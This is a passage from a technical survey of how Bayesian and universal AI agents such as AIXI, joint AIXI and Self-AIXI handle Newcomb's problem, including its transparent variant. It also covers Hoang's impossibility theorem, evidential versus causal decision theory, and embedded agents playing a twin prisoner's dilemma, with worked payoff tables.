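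In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues obtain a better result for Bayesian players who know their own payoffs and see every action in a repeated game. These players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing policy alone. The proof requires all players to use the same reflective oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. A Newcomb predictor would also have to share the agent's oracle, since otherwise the two could disagree about what the agent's program does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes reflective oracles as a very general solution to the grain of truth problem, but notes that agents based on them have major limitations.

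### Hoang's impossibility theorem

The results for continuous problems guarantee that a ratifiable policy exists. Hoang constructs a problem in which an agent must expect to choose badly. He divides an agent into an epistemic system, which assigns probabilities to everything, including the agent's next decision, and a decision system, which makes the choice. The epistemic system gives every option a positive probability, because otherwise it couldn't predict the consequences of options it had ruled out.

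There are n closed boxes, and the agent may choose one. The predictor has the same data and prior as the agent's epistemic system, so it can compute the probability that this system assigns to each choice. It goes through the boxes in order and puts the prize in the first one whose probability of being chosen is at most 1/n. Such a box must exist, because n probabilities above 1/n would add up to more than 1. The epistemic system can make the same calculation and work out where the prize is. But it still assigns a probability of at most 1/n to the agent choosing that box, and so at least 1 − 1/n to the agent choosing a box that is empty by its own calculation. With ten boxes, that probability is at least 90%.

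Updating on this knowledge doesn't help the agent. If its epistemic system became more confident that the agent would choose the box with the prize, the predictor would have put the prize elsewhere. Hoang concludes that no decision algorithm can always choose what its own epistemic system considers best.

A similar problem arises if the predictor uses the agent's actual policy instead of its beliefs. No policy is ratifiable, because a ratifiable policy would have to choose the box with the prize every time, and the predictor never puts the prize in a box that the agent is certain to choose. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues' existence theorem, because the prize moves abruptly from one box to another when a probability crosses 1/n, which makes the problem discontinuous.

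Hoang's theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because the problem can't be posed in AIXI's framework. Percepts there can't depend on how likely an action was, so no environment can base the reward on AIXI's uncertainty about its choice. Hoang regards this as a weakness of the framework, since a real agent is part of its environment and something else there could analyse it.

This exemption wouldn't help AIXI if it faced the version that uses its policy. Except when options tied, it would choose one box with certainty and find it empty every time. An agent that chose uniformly at random among the n boxes would find the prize in one round out of n on average, which is the best any policy can do.

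Hoang also works out when a Bayesian who does assign probabilities to its own choices would prefer one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Let p be the agent's probability that it will one-box, and suppose the predictor has the same prior and all of the agent's data, plus possibly more. The predictor's own probability of one-boxing is uncertain from the agent's point of view, with variance σ². With a small prize r and a large prize R, one-boxing has at least as high an expected payoff if and only if

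$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}\ge\frac{r}{R}$$

The left side measures how much more the agent expects the predictor to know about its choice than the agent itself knows. If the agent knows its own policy and the predictor knows nothing more, σ² is 0 and the agent prefers two-boxing. But a small advantage for the predictor reverses this preference. With the usual prizes and p = 0.5, the agent prefers one-boxing if it expects the predictor's probability to typically differ from its own by about 1.6 percentage points.

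## What changes when the agent can see into both boxes?

If both boxes are transparent, the agent knows before choosing whether the million is there. A policy-based predictor still rewards an agent that would leave the $1,000 behind, but the agent can no longer learn this by comparing the payoffs of its actions. Whenever it sees the million, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one.

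### What the predictor forecasts

In the usual statement, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing the million. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes the theory of rational choice of that name, credits this version to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006. Because the predictor forecasts only the agent's response to a full box, an agent that sees an empty box can take the $1,000 without affecting the forecast.

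The predictor could also go by what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, or by some combination of the two responses. Some descriptions instead have it forecast the agent's actual choice, whatever the agent sees. With a predictor that never makes a mistake, the payouts are as follows:

| Agent's policy | Predictor goes by the response to a full box | Predictor goes by the response to an empty box | Predictor goes by the actual choice |
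|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One-box only if the box is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | No correct forecast exists |

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that no predictor can follow the rule in the last column for every agent. An agent that one-boxes only when the box is empty makes every forecast wrong, so even 99% accuracy is impossible. If the agent one-boxes only when the box is full, either forecast comes true, and the rule doesn't determine which one the predictor makes.

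An act-matching predictor can't exist for every agent in the transparent game, because an agent can follow a policy that defeats it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes two solutions. One is to forbid agents from following that policy. The other, which the paper adopts, is to let the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision. Unless stated otherwise, the predictor below is policy-based and bases its prediction on how the agent would respond to a full box.

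### The contents become an earlier percept

In the opaque game, the agent learned the contents only from the payout, so a matching program could read the action before setting the contents. In the transparent game, the agent sees the contents before it acts. AIXI's cycle always runs from an action to a percept, so the agent sees the boxes for round t at the end of round t − 1, along with that round's payout.

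Let $x_t$ be what the agent sees, full or empty. A chronological model can give a probability of the form

$$\nu(x_t\mid h_{<t})\qquad\text{but not}\qquad\nu(x_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

What the agent sees in the boxes can depend on any of its past actions, but not on its next one. A program that matched the transparent problem would have to show the agent the box's contents before reading the action that determines them.

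Once the agent sees a full box, two-boxing gains it $1,000 in the current round. AIXI will one-box only if it expects two-boxing to cost it more than that in later rounds, after discounting. An exception arises because AIXI's class includes programs in which the visible million vanishes if the agent takes both boxes. These programs are chronological because the payout comes after the act. An agent that has always one-boxed has no evidence against them, but two-boxing once at a full box would refute them.

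### A predictor that errs once in a hundred

Suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but makes the wrong forecast in 1% of rounds. An agent that one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty earns on average

$$0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000=990{,}010$$

An agent that always two-boxes earns

$$0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$$

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the same two figures. The other two policies complete the comparison:

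| Agent's policy | Rounds with a full box | Payout from a full box | Payout from an empty box | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box only if the box is full | 99% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | 99% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | 1% | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box only if the box is empty | 1% | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

The best policy earns $979,010 more per round than always two-boxing because it makes full boxes common. Each time the box is full, though, it earns $1,000 less than two-boxing would.

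A learner that keeps a separate average payout for each action, given what it sees, will wrongly conclude that it should two-box when the box is full. At a full box, one-boxing always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,001,000, so one trial of each action settles the averages. In the opaque game, empty boxes lowered an ε-greedy learner's average for two-boxing, which brought it back to one-boxing. In the transparent game, empty boxes affect only the averages for empty boxes, so the learner keeps preferring to two-box when it sees a full one.

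Exploration raises the agent's earnings, but the agent doesn't learn why. In the formula that Aryal and colleagues used for their noisy predictor, the box is full with probability 0.01 + 0.98p, where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes when it sees a full box. A two-boxer that lets a fair coin decide in one round out of ten has p = 0.05, so it finds the million in about 6% of rounds and earns about $60,000 per round on average, compared with $11,000 without exploration. But the extra full boxes come from its policy, so they are just as common when the coin makes it two-box as when the coin makes it one-box. To notice the benefit, the agent would have to compare its average earnings at different rates of exploration.

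Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable memoryless policy in this game, so by the theorem of Bell and colleagues, a value-based learner that explores forever can't settle on any other policy.

### When the predictor never errs

With a perfect predictor, an agent that would two-box at a full box never sees one, so it can't learn from what full boxes pay. It collects $1,000 each round, almost a million dollars less than it would get if it were disposed to one-box at a full box. Trying one-boxing at an empty box doesn't help, because it pays nothing and doesn't change the prediction, which depends on what the agent would do at a full box.

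If the agent's calculation called for one-boxing when it saw a full box, even as an experiment, the predictor would foresee this and put the million in the box in the same round. The agent wouldn't have to wait for the predictor to fill the box by mistake before it could try one-boxing.

Evidential decision theory needs the probability of each outcome given what the agent sees and does. If the predictor is never wrong, a two-boxer has zero probability of seeing a full box. An agent certain to one-box when it sees a full box has zero probability of two-boxing there. In both cases, the probability of any outcome, given that the agent sees the million and takes both boxes, is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Arbital's entry avoids this by stipulating that the predictor could be wrong. Everitt and colleagues similarly require every action to have a positive probability, because their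 agents couldn't otherwise consider it.

AIXI avoids this difficulty because its models take actions as inputs, so it never divides by the probability of an action. It only needs the mixture to give its past percepts a positive probability, given its past actions. This always holds, because the class contains a program that produces any given finite series of percepts. If AIXI saw a full box after a million empty ones, it would discard every program that had ruled this out and plan with the rest.

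In an online exchange, a developer of infra-Bayesianism, the framework behind Aryal and colleagues' agent, claimed without offering a proof that a classical reinforcement learner converges to the optimal reward in the repeated version of the original Newcomb problem, but not in repeated Newcomb-like games in general. Her claim about the original problem holds for simple learners that keep trying both actions against an act-matching predictor, but with a policy-based predictor the outcome can depend on how the learner starts and explores. The transparent game with 1% error is an example of the failure she described, since the learner described above ends up with $11,000 a round instead of $990,010.

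She was more cautious about the error-free transparent game. She thought we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in it, though she called this view debatable. The best policy may require a particular response to an observation that the agent's own hypothesis rules out. An agent that makes such an observation has to discard the hypothesis and act on the ones that remain.

One example of her point is the predictor that fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it empty. The agent does best with a policy of one-boxing when the box is empty, and if the predictor is perfect, an agent with this policy never sees an empty box. If one appears anyway, the agent must conclude that it was wrong about the predictor, and it then has no reason to leave the $1,000. But a perfect predictor would foresee this reasoning and leave the box empty. If the predictor had a 1% error rate, the agent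 could treat an empty box as bad luck and keep both its hypothesis about the predictor and its policy.

The same researcher suspected that an impossibility theorem applies to learners in these error-free games, but she did not prove one. She also corrected herself, saying that an agent in a later variant of her framework would one-box in the repeated game where the forecast concerns a full box, though it could still fail in more complicated games. Her opponent in the exchange still wanted learners that solve such problems despite the difficulty.

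### Could a false belief rescue the agent?

AIXI will leave the $1,000 behind if it expects two-boxing to reduce its later rewards. A policy-based predictor doesn't respond to past acts themselves, but AIXI might believe that it does. The following analysis uses invented weights to illustrate this and is not a published theorem.

Suppose the predictor errs in 1% of rounds, and the agent has one-boxed at every full box so far. It has therefore found the million in about 99% of rounds. Consider two explanations:

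- **Credit:** The box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent one-boxed the last time it saw a full box, and with probability 0.01 if it two-boxed.
- **Luck:** The box is full with probability 0.99 whatever the agent does.

If the predictor really did base its predictions on history, credit could be the correct explanation. Here it is false, but it leads the agent to the best policy. As long as the agent one-boxes when it sees full boxes, both explanations give every percept the same probability, so their relative odds remain the same as in the prior.

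In a cruder version of credit, the box's contents depend on the agent's last act of any kind. This version fails as soon as the predictor makes a mistake. The agent sees an empty box and takes both. If the next box is full anyway, as it probably is, the odds of the cruder version against luck fall by a factor of 99.

The agent could test credit by two-boxing once at a full box. If luck is true, it gains $1,000 immediately and an average of $990 in every later round. If credit is true, the next full box is about 100 rounds away, and only then can the agent restore its record. In an unforgiving version of credit, two-boxing once at a full box makes every later box 99% likely to be empty. The table shows how probable each version has to be, relative to luck, for the agent to keep one-boxing, assuming the first box after the test settles whether credit or luck is true.

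| Discount factor | Odds needed for credit | Odds needed for unforgiving credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 to 816 | 1 to 889 |
| 0.99 | 1 to 492 | 1 to 979 |
| 0.999 | 1 to 90 | 1 to 988 |
| 0.9999 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 989 |

A more patient agent has more reason to run the test in the ordinary version, because the loss is temporary while the extra $1,000 would continue forever. In the unforgiving version, the loss is permanent too, so patience makes little difference.

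A random fault would provide a real test of credit against luck. Suppose the agent sees a full box and takes both boxes by accident, while its policy still calls for one-boxing. The predictor goes by the policy, so the next box is almost certainly full. Seeing it full cuts the odds of credit against luck by a factor of 99. If the two started out equally probable, the odds would be 1 to 99 after the first accident, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep one-boxing. After the second, the odds would be 1 to 9,801, and the agent would choose to take both boxes.

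A deliberate test goes differently because the predictor knows about it in advance. If the agent's calculation calls for two-boxing the next time it sees a full box, the next box will be empty with probability 0.99, so the agent usually can't carry out the test. The probability of this empty box was only 0.01 under both the credit and luck hypotheses, so their relative odds don't change. Both become less probable relative to programs in which the boxes have stopped being full. The agent has lost the million before doing anything different, and no program in AIXI's class can compute exactly what the agent was about to do.

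The agent may still return to one-boxing. It might now consider a program in which one-boxing at a full box would bring the full boxes back. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this is worthwhile if the agent gives that program odds better than about 1 to 8,800 against one in which the boxes stay nearly always empty. As soon as the agent is ready to one-box at a full box, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.99. The agent then one-boxes, and if it continues to do so, it keeps finding full boxes, which seems to confirm the false program. Whether the agent would keep one-boxing or later want to test two-boxing again depends on the other programs in the mixture.

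The agent can go on believing in unforgiving credit even after it accidentally two-boxes at a full box. Suppose unforgiving credit and luck are the only explanations that matter. After the accident, two-boxing is the best choice under both, because one-boxing has no benefit under luck and no longer has any under unforgiving credit. The agent therefore switches to two-boxing, the predictor responds, and the boxes become empty, as unforgiving credit predicted. The belief is wrong about how the predictor works, but the agent's reaction to it makes its forecasts accurate. The agent then averages $11,000 a round.

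AIXI doesn't randomise, so without a fault or a decision to test, either form of credit can last forever. The unforgiving version can do so if its program is at most nine bits longer than the program for luck. That seems possible, since the program only has to check the record for one kind of act. But the full mixture also contains programs that would reward two-boxing with more full boxes, and nobody has calculated the net effect.

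### Choosing whether to look

Everitt and colleagues study a single game, "Newcomb with Looking", in which the agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box and then decides how many boxes to take. They compare three decision theories. Action-evidential theory treats the agent's next action as evidence about the box. Policy-evidential theory also treats the agent's planned future actions as evidence. Causal theory treats neither as evidence. Each agent initially gives the box a 50% chance of being full, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

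| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

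The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it is indifferent to looking. Once the action-evidential agent looks, its action gives it no new evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes. It expects $990,000 if it doesn't look and at most $501,000 if it does, and would therefore pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed.

The policy-evidential agent assigns the same value, $990,000, to the plan to look and then one-box and the plan to one-box without looking. But it can't carry out the first plan, because after seeing a full box it values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so it would two-box. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent will still want to follow later, so it has to choose the plan not to look. They regard one-boxing and being indifferent to looking as the winning behaviour, which none of the three theories recommends.

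The policy "one-box only if full" has a low value here because this game differs from the transparent problem above. Everitt and colleagues' model links the box's contents to the agent's actual choice, even after the agent has looked. An agent with this policy makes the prediction correct whether the box is full or empty, so the policy is no evidence that the box is full. If the predictor instead bases its prediction on how the agent would respond to a full box, the same policy is the best one and earns $990,010.

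AIXI could learn from experience not to look. The following many-round example is an illustration and does not come from Everitt and colleagues. Suppose a policy-based predictor with a 1% error rate forecasts the agent's final choice, and AIXI takes one box when it hasn't looked and both when it has. It averages $990,000 in rounds where it doesn't look and $11,000 in rounds where it does. Because the action of looking comes before the observation of the contents, a chronological program can make the contents depend on whether AIXI looks. After enough rounds of both kinds, AIXI would expect to find an empty box when it looked, and would stop looking. It could learn this without understanding that the predictor was responding to its plan for what to do after looking.

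*Functional Decision Theory* criticizes evidential decision theory for this kind of avoidance, arguing that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for receiving information.

### Should one take both boxes at the sight of a million?

According to *Functional Decision Theory*, the most common view is that two-boxing is rational here. The argument is simpler than in the opaque game. The agent can see the million and will get it either way, so taking only that box would mean giving up the money in the other one with nothing to gain in its current situation. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing for the same reason as before. Evidential decision theory now agrees, because the agent can already see the contents and its choice gives no further evidence about them.

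The reply is that agents who reason this way almost never see a full box. *Functional Decision Theory* supports this by comparing the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The problem treats dying as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, just as the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 once it has seen the million. Many people still think the traveller should pay. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that the two problems have the same structure, and that people's intuitions about them differ because of framing or a sense that the traveller owes the driver something.

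Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves in advance to one-box on seeing a full box, if they could, because this would raise their expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. *Functional Decision Theory* argues from this preference for precommitment that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act, even if it never had the chance to bind itself. Some causal decision theorists reject this step and hold that the resulting inconsistency over time is rational.

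The dispute is therefore about when to evaluate the choice, and whether to evaluate the act or the rule behind it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds that, to one-box, an agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single action, and must evaluate that rule without updating on what it has just seen. If it does both, even causal and evidential theories recommend one-boxing. An agent that chooses a rule after updating on the full box generally still two-boxes.

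Sources disagree about whether both changes are necessary. Arbital's entry describes a theory that updates on seeing the million but still one-boxes. An agent following this theory reasons that if its algorithm had produced the answer "take both boxes", the box would have been empty. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, however, the updating version of functional decision theory two-boxes. The two accounts differ over whether an agent that sees a full box may suppose that the box would have been empty if the agent's algorithm had answered differently.

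In a repeated game, the reply from policy choice is persuasive as advice on what policy to build into an agent, because the agent faces the predictor with the same policy in every round and the difference of $979,010 a round affects what it actually earns. The reply is less useful as a description of AIXI, which evaluates each action after taking into account what it has just seen.

AIXI can respond to a precommitment it makes through an observable action, though. Everitt and colleagues describe a related one-shot game with an opaque box, in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that charges it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, while the evidential agents refuse because they would one-box anyway.

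Suppose that in the transparent game AIXI may deposit $1,001 before each forecast, and gets it back unless it sees a million and takes both boxes. After a deposit, one-boxing when the box is full earns $1 more than two-boxing. The predictor therefore fills the box in 99% of the rounds with a deposit, and those rounds average $990,010. If AIXI has tried rounds with and without a deposit, it can learn to make one every time, because the deposit comes before AIXI sees the box, so a chronological program can connect the deposit to what AIXI sees.

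## Does an agent that also predicts its own actions learn something different?

AIXI's models take its actions as inputs and don't predict them. An agent could instead use a joint model, which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. Choosing one box would then be evidence about the contents before any money arrived, which favours one-boxing. But a joint model also learns how the agent usually behaves, and an agent that can already predict its own choice well may learn little from making it.

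### The action as evidence

Everitt and colleagues model one round of the opaque game in this way. The hidden state is a full or an empty box, each with probability 0.5. If the box is full, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99. If it is empty, the agent two-boxes with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the act of one-boxing raises the probability of a full box to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.99}{0.5\times 0.99+0.5\times 0.01}=0.99$$

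and two-boxing lowers it to 0.01.

The same thing happens in a mixture ρ of many joint models λ. When the agent takes action a after history h, each model gains or loses weight according to how strongly it expected that action:

$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

The payout e then changes the weights again, by the factor λ(e | ha)/ρ(e | ha). AIXI's update contains only a factor for the payout.

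A joint model can also determine the box's contents first and then generate an action that agrees with them 99% of the time. This follows the order of events that two-boxers insist on, but the model still assigns probability 0.99 to the million once the agent has one-boxed.

Having the agent also predict its own actions weakens the forum argument that a mature AIXI would two-box in a single trial. In that argument, a physics-like program needed a special clause to make the box's contents depend on AIXI's action. A physics-like joint program doesn't need that clause, because it can treat the agent like any other player. One-boxing is then evidence that the box is full, unless the program can already predict the agent's choice from the history.

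### Three ways to value a plan

With more than one round, an agent has to decide which of its actions to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions for a plan π, and all of them have the form

$$V(ha)=\sum_e P(e)\,\big[u(e)+V(hae)\big]$$

Here V(hae) is the value of continuing with π after the percept e, and the agent adds up utilities over a fixed lifetime without discounting. The value functions differ in the probability P(e) of the next percept:

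$$\text{Action-evidential:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid ha)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha)$$

$$\text{Policy-evidential:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid ha,\pi)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha,\pi)$$

$$\text{Causal:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha)$$

The agent's model is μ, and s is the hidden state. All three agents use their past actions as evidence about s. As in Newcomb with Looking, the evidential agents also use either their next action or their whole plan as evidence.

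A single round has no later actions, so the two evidential formulas agree. As before, they favour one-boxing, while the causal formula favours two-boxing.

The two evidential agents can differ in a longer game. Suppose a lifelong trait determines both the contents of the box and the agent's choices, and the agent plays two rounds. If one-boxing now makes the first box 99% likely to be full, a plan to one-box in both rounds makes it about 99.99% likely. This difference would rarely change a choice, but Everitt and colleagues give an example where planned actions do. An agent may carry a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, and can pay a doctor to remove the parasite. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3 and going at −4, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets and takes this as a sign of health. It values skipping the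 doctor at about −3.5, so it skips.

The causal agent's choice depends on what the modeller counts as a hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the differences between them as chance, without changing the probability of any action or percept. The evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one. In Newcomb's problem, the merged model has a 99% chance of the million after one-boxing instead of a box that was full or empty before the choice, so even the causal agent one-boxes. AIXI's matching model describes the game the same way. How to divide uncertainty between hidden states and chance was still an open question when Everitt and colleagues wrote.

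### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to give AIXI a joint model is to let its programs generate the whole sequence of actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its universal mixture is

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)$$

where ν now ranges over lower semicomputable models of the whole sequence. To forecast a payout, the agent conditions on its history and current action:

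$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\sum_\nu \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}\,\nu(e\mid ha)$$

The agent then plans as AIXI does, but uses this forecast instead of AIXI's. Models that predicted the agent's actions gain weight, so the agent follows a kind of action-evidential decision theory. It doesn't treat the later actions it intends to take as evidence.

Joint AIXI would forecast with essentially the same mixture as AIXI if its prior made the agent's policy and its environment independent. It can differ from AIXI because some short programs use the same mechanism to generate both the agent's choices and the payouts.

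Predicting its own actions as well can make an agent worse at predicting rewards. The paper's example is a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action. For some infinite sequences of actions, the joint mixture never learns this rule reliably. Infinitely often, its probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds falls to zero. AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way, because the environment gives every correct reward a probability of 1, which keeps the product under AIXI's mixture from ever falling below that environment's prior weight.

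A game with a perfect act-matching predictor is this copying environment with different labels. The only payouts are $1,000,000 after one-boxing and $1,000 after two-boxing. The theorem therefore applies, and for some sequences of choices, joint AIXI's forecasts of these payouts never become reliable.

A positive theorem in the same paper limits the problem. Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The normalised mixture divides each probability by their total. The theorem shows that, for any deterministic environment in the class and any infinite sequence of actions, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1.

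Together, the two theorems show that the original mixture's mistake here is to leave too much probability on there being no further payout. Normalising preserves the ratio between the probabilities of the two payouts, and after it the correct payout's probability approaches 1. The wrong payout's probability must therefore become negligible compared with the correct one's, even along the bad sequences. Along such a sequence, joint AIXI would keep suspecting that the game was about to stop, but it wouldn't come to expect an empty box after one-boxing. This inference covers only the action taken in each round, so it doesn't help an agent that never tries one-boxing.

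A simple comparison suggests why learning usually works, though it is not the paper's proof. Suppose program B gives each of the agent's actions a probability of 0.99 but each correct payout only 0.6. It gains weight relative to a program that predicts payouts perfectly but treats the actions as coin tosses (0.594 per round against 0.5). A corrected program could keep B's forecasts of the actions and predict the payouts perfectly. It would gain on B by a factor of 1.67 per round, so even if it were 100 bits longer, it would overtake B after 136 rounds. But such a correction may not exist for every program in the class. A program has to approximate the probabilities of whole histories from below, and it may not be possible to approximate the probability of one action given the past in this way.

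Neither theorem settles the usual game, in which the predictor is 99% accurate. The positive result covers only deterministic environments. Whether it extends to random ones is an open question, though the paper describes this as unlikely.

The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The paper makes this assumption because joint AIXI is harder to compute than the programs in its class, so its policy lies outside that class. In a real game, joint AIXI would choose the actions itself, and it may never produce the bad sequences. How well it learns under its own policy is unknown. If the programs can consult a reflective oracle, the agent's policy can lie within the class, which removes the reason to treat its actions as adversarial.

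### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that do have an accurate hypothesis about themselves. Each hypothesis, called a universe, is a joint model of the agent and its environment, as Joint AIXI's programs are. An embedded Bayesian agent keeps a mixture ρ of universes and updates it on both its actions and its percepts. Its embedded best response is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward, using ρ(e | ha) as the probability of each percept. This is again action-evidential decision theory. The agent does not directly use its forecast of its own behaviour to choose, but its actions affect which universes it believes in.

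The main results require the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability, so that the agent can work out what to expect after any action. The mixture must also have a grain of truth, which here means a positive weight on the universe that contains the real environment and the agent's real policy. Under these two conditions, the agent's predictions of its payouts and its own actions converge to the truth.

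The ordinary class of computable universes doesn't meet the grain-of-truth condition, because the agent itself is too hard to compute. The paper extends the class with reflective oracles, or with a new device that answers queries about the mixture's own predictions. The new device limits how many queries a program can make for each output, so with this device the agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

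When several such agents play a repeated game and see each other's actions, they converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own joint beliefs. Those beliefs are nearly accurate about what actually happens, but they may be wrong about what would happen after actions that nobody takes.

The closest example to Newcomb's problem is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agents care only about the current round and don't know at first that they are copies. Each initially assigns probability α to the opponent having the same policy, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from the same prior.

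In this example, an agent cooperates when the probability c that its opponent is a copy exceeds one half. Cooperating always subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, but it also makes the opponent's cooperation more likely by exactly c, which adds 2c to the expected reward.

The agents' own moves are evidence about whether the opponent is a copy. Let m be the prior probability that a policy would have defected in every round so far against a defector. Two independent policies would both have done so with probability m², and two copies with probability m, so these moves multiply the odds that the opponent is a copy by 1/m. The table below illustrates this for α = 0.2 and invented values of m.

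| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

The paper shows that once the agents start cooperating in this way, they continue forever. If α is too low, they always defect. When m falls toward 0.1, for example, they cooperate only if α is above about 0.09.

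Newcomb's prizes make this much easier. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor either runs a copy of its policy or fills the box by an unrelated rule, drawn from the same prior. One-boxing raises the chance of the million by c and costs $1,000, so it pays when c exceeds 0.001. An agent with α = 0.2 would one-box in the first round. As m falls toward 0.1, any α above about 0.0001 would eventually be enough.

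An ordinary Bayesian agent can reach the same result without predicting itself. The paper replaces the copy hypothesis with an environment in which the opponent's move equals the agent's move, with the same prior weight α. The odds then change in the same way, and the agent starts cooperating under the same condition. The joint model has no advantage here because both of its hypotheses predict the agent's moves equally well.

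The two agents have different reasons for cooperating. The embedded agent treats its choice as evidence about what a similar opponent will choose, while the ordinary agent believes that its choice causes the opponent's. The paper calls that causal belief incorrect and argues that the embedded agent has better grounds for a high α. A universe with two identical agents has a description only about half as long as one with two different agents, whereas an environment that copies the agent's moves looks ad hoc.

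This advantage seems less clear in Newcomb's problem. AIXI's matching program only has to read the action from its input, while a joint model that explains the match through a copy of the agent also has to describe the agent.

### Predicting one's own later choices

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions but doesn't use them as evidence about the world. It has one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies, which it updates on actions. So choosing to one-box doesn't change its beliefs about the box, and it learns about the predictor the same way AIXI does.

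Self-AIXI differs from AIXI in how it plans. AIXI assumes it will choose the best action in every later round. Self-AIXI assumes it will act in later rounds as its policy mixture predicts, and picks the best current action given that. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain extra assumptions. As it learns that it always improves on its predicted policy by one step, it starts to predict those improvements, and its effective planning horizon grows.

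A history-based predictor with a long memory can prevent this. Suppose the box is full only if the last ten choices were all one box, and Self-AIXI has an empty record and expects to two-box from the next round on. Taking one box now costs $1,000 and gains nothing, because the two-boxing it expects would end the streak before it reached ten. Self-AIXI therefore two-boxes, which confirms its prediction. AIXI would one-box long enough to fill the box if it knew the rule and had a discount factor of, say, 0.99.

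This doesn't contradict the convergence result, which assumes that no single action leads to a position with much more room for improvement than the agent's usual action does. With discount factor γ, the ratio between the two must stay below 1/γ. Here the ratio is above 1/γ, because one-boxing once brings the full boxes a round closer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that universal mixtures over universes don't satisfy the assumption either. Its embedded agents don't need the assumption if they plan further ahead as they age.

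If the predictor bases its prediction only on the agent's last choice, one-boxing once is enough to put the million in the next box, even if the agent expects to take both boxes in that round.

### Does self-knowledge remove the correlation?

If an evidential agent already knows everything relevant about itself, its choice may no longer tell it anything about the box.

The lifelong trait shows this most clearly. Suppose the agent is certain that it is either a one-boxer, whose box is always full, or a two-boxer, whose box is always empty, and that each type follows its habit in 99% of rounds. The agent one-boxes in the first round and finds the million, so it knows it is a one-boxer. In the second round it expects a full box whatever it does, so it takes both boxes, as a causal agent would, because evidential and causal agents choose alike once they know the hidden state.

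If the trait model is true, the agent is right to take both boxes. If the predictor is act-matching, an agent that takes both will almost certainly find an empty box, which the trait model ruled out. It must then replace that model with one in which each forecast matches the corresponding choice. Repeated play therefore lets the agent learn whether the correlation between forecast and choice disappears once it knows its type.

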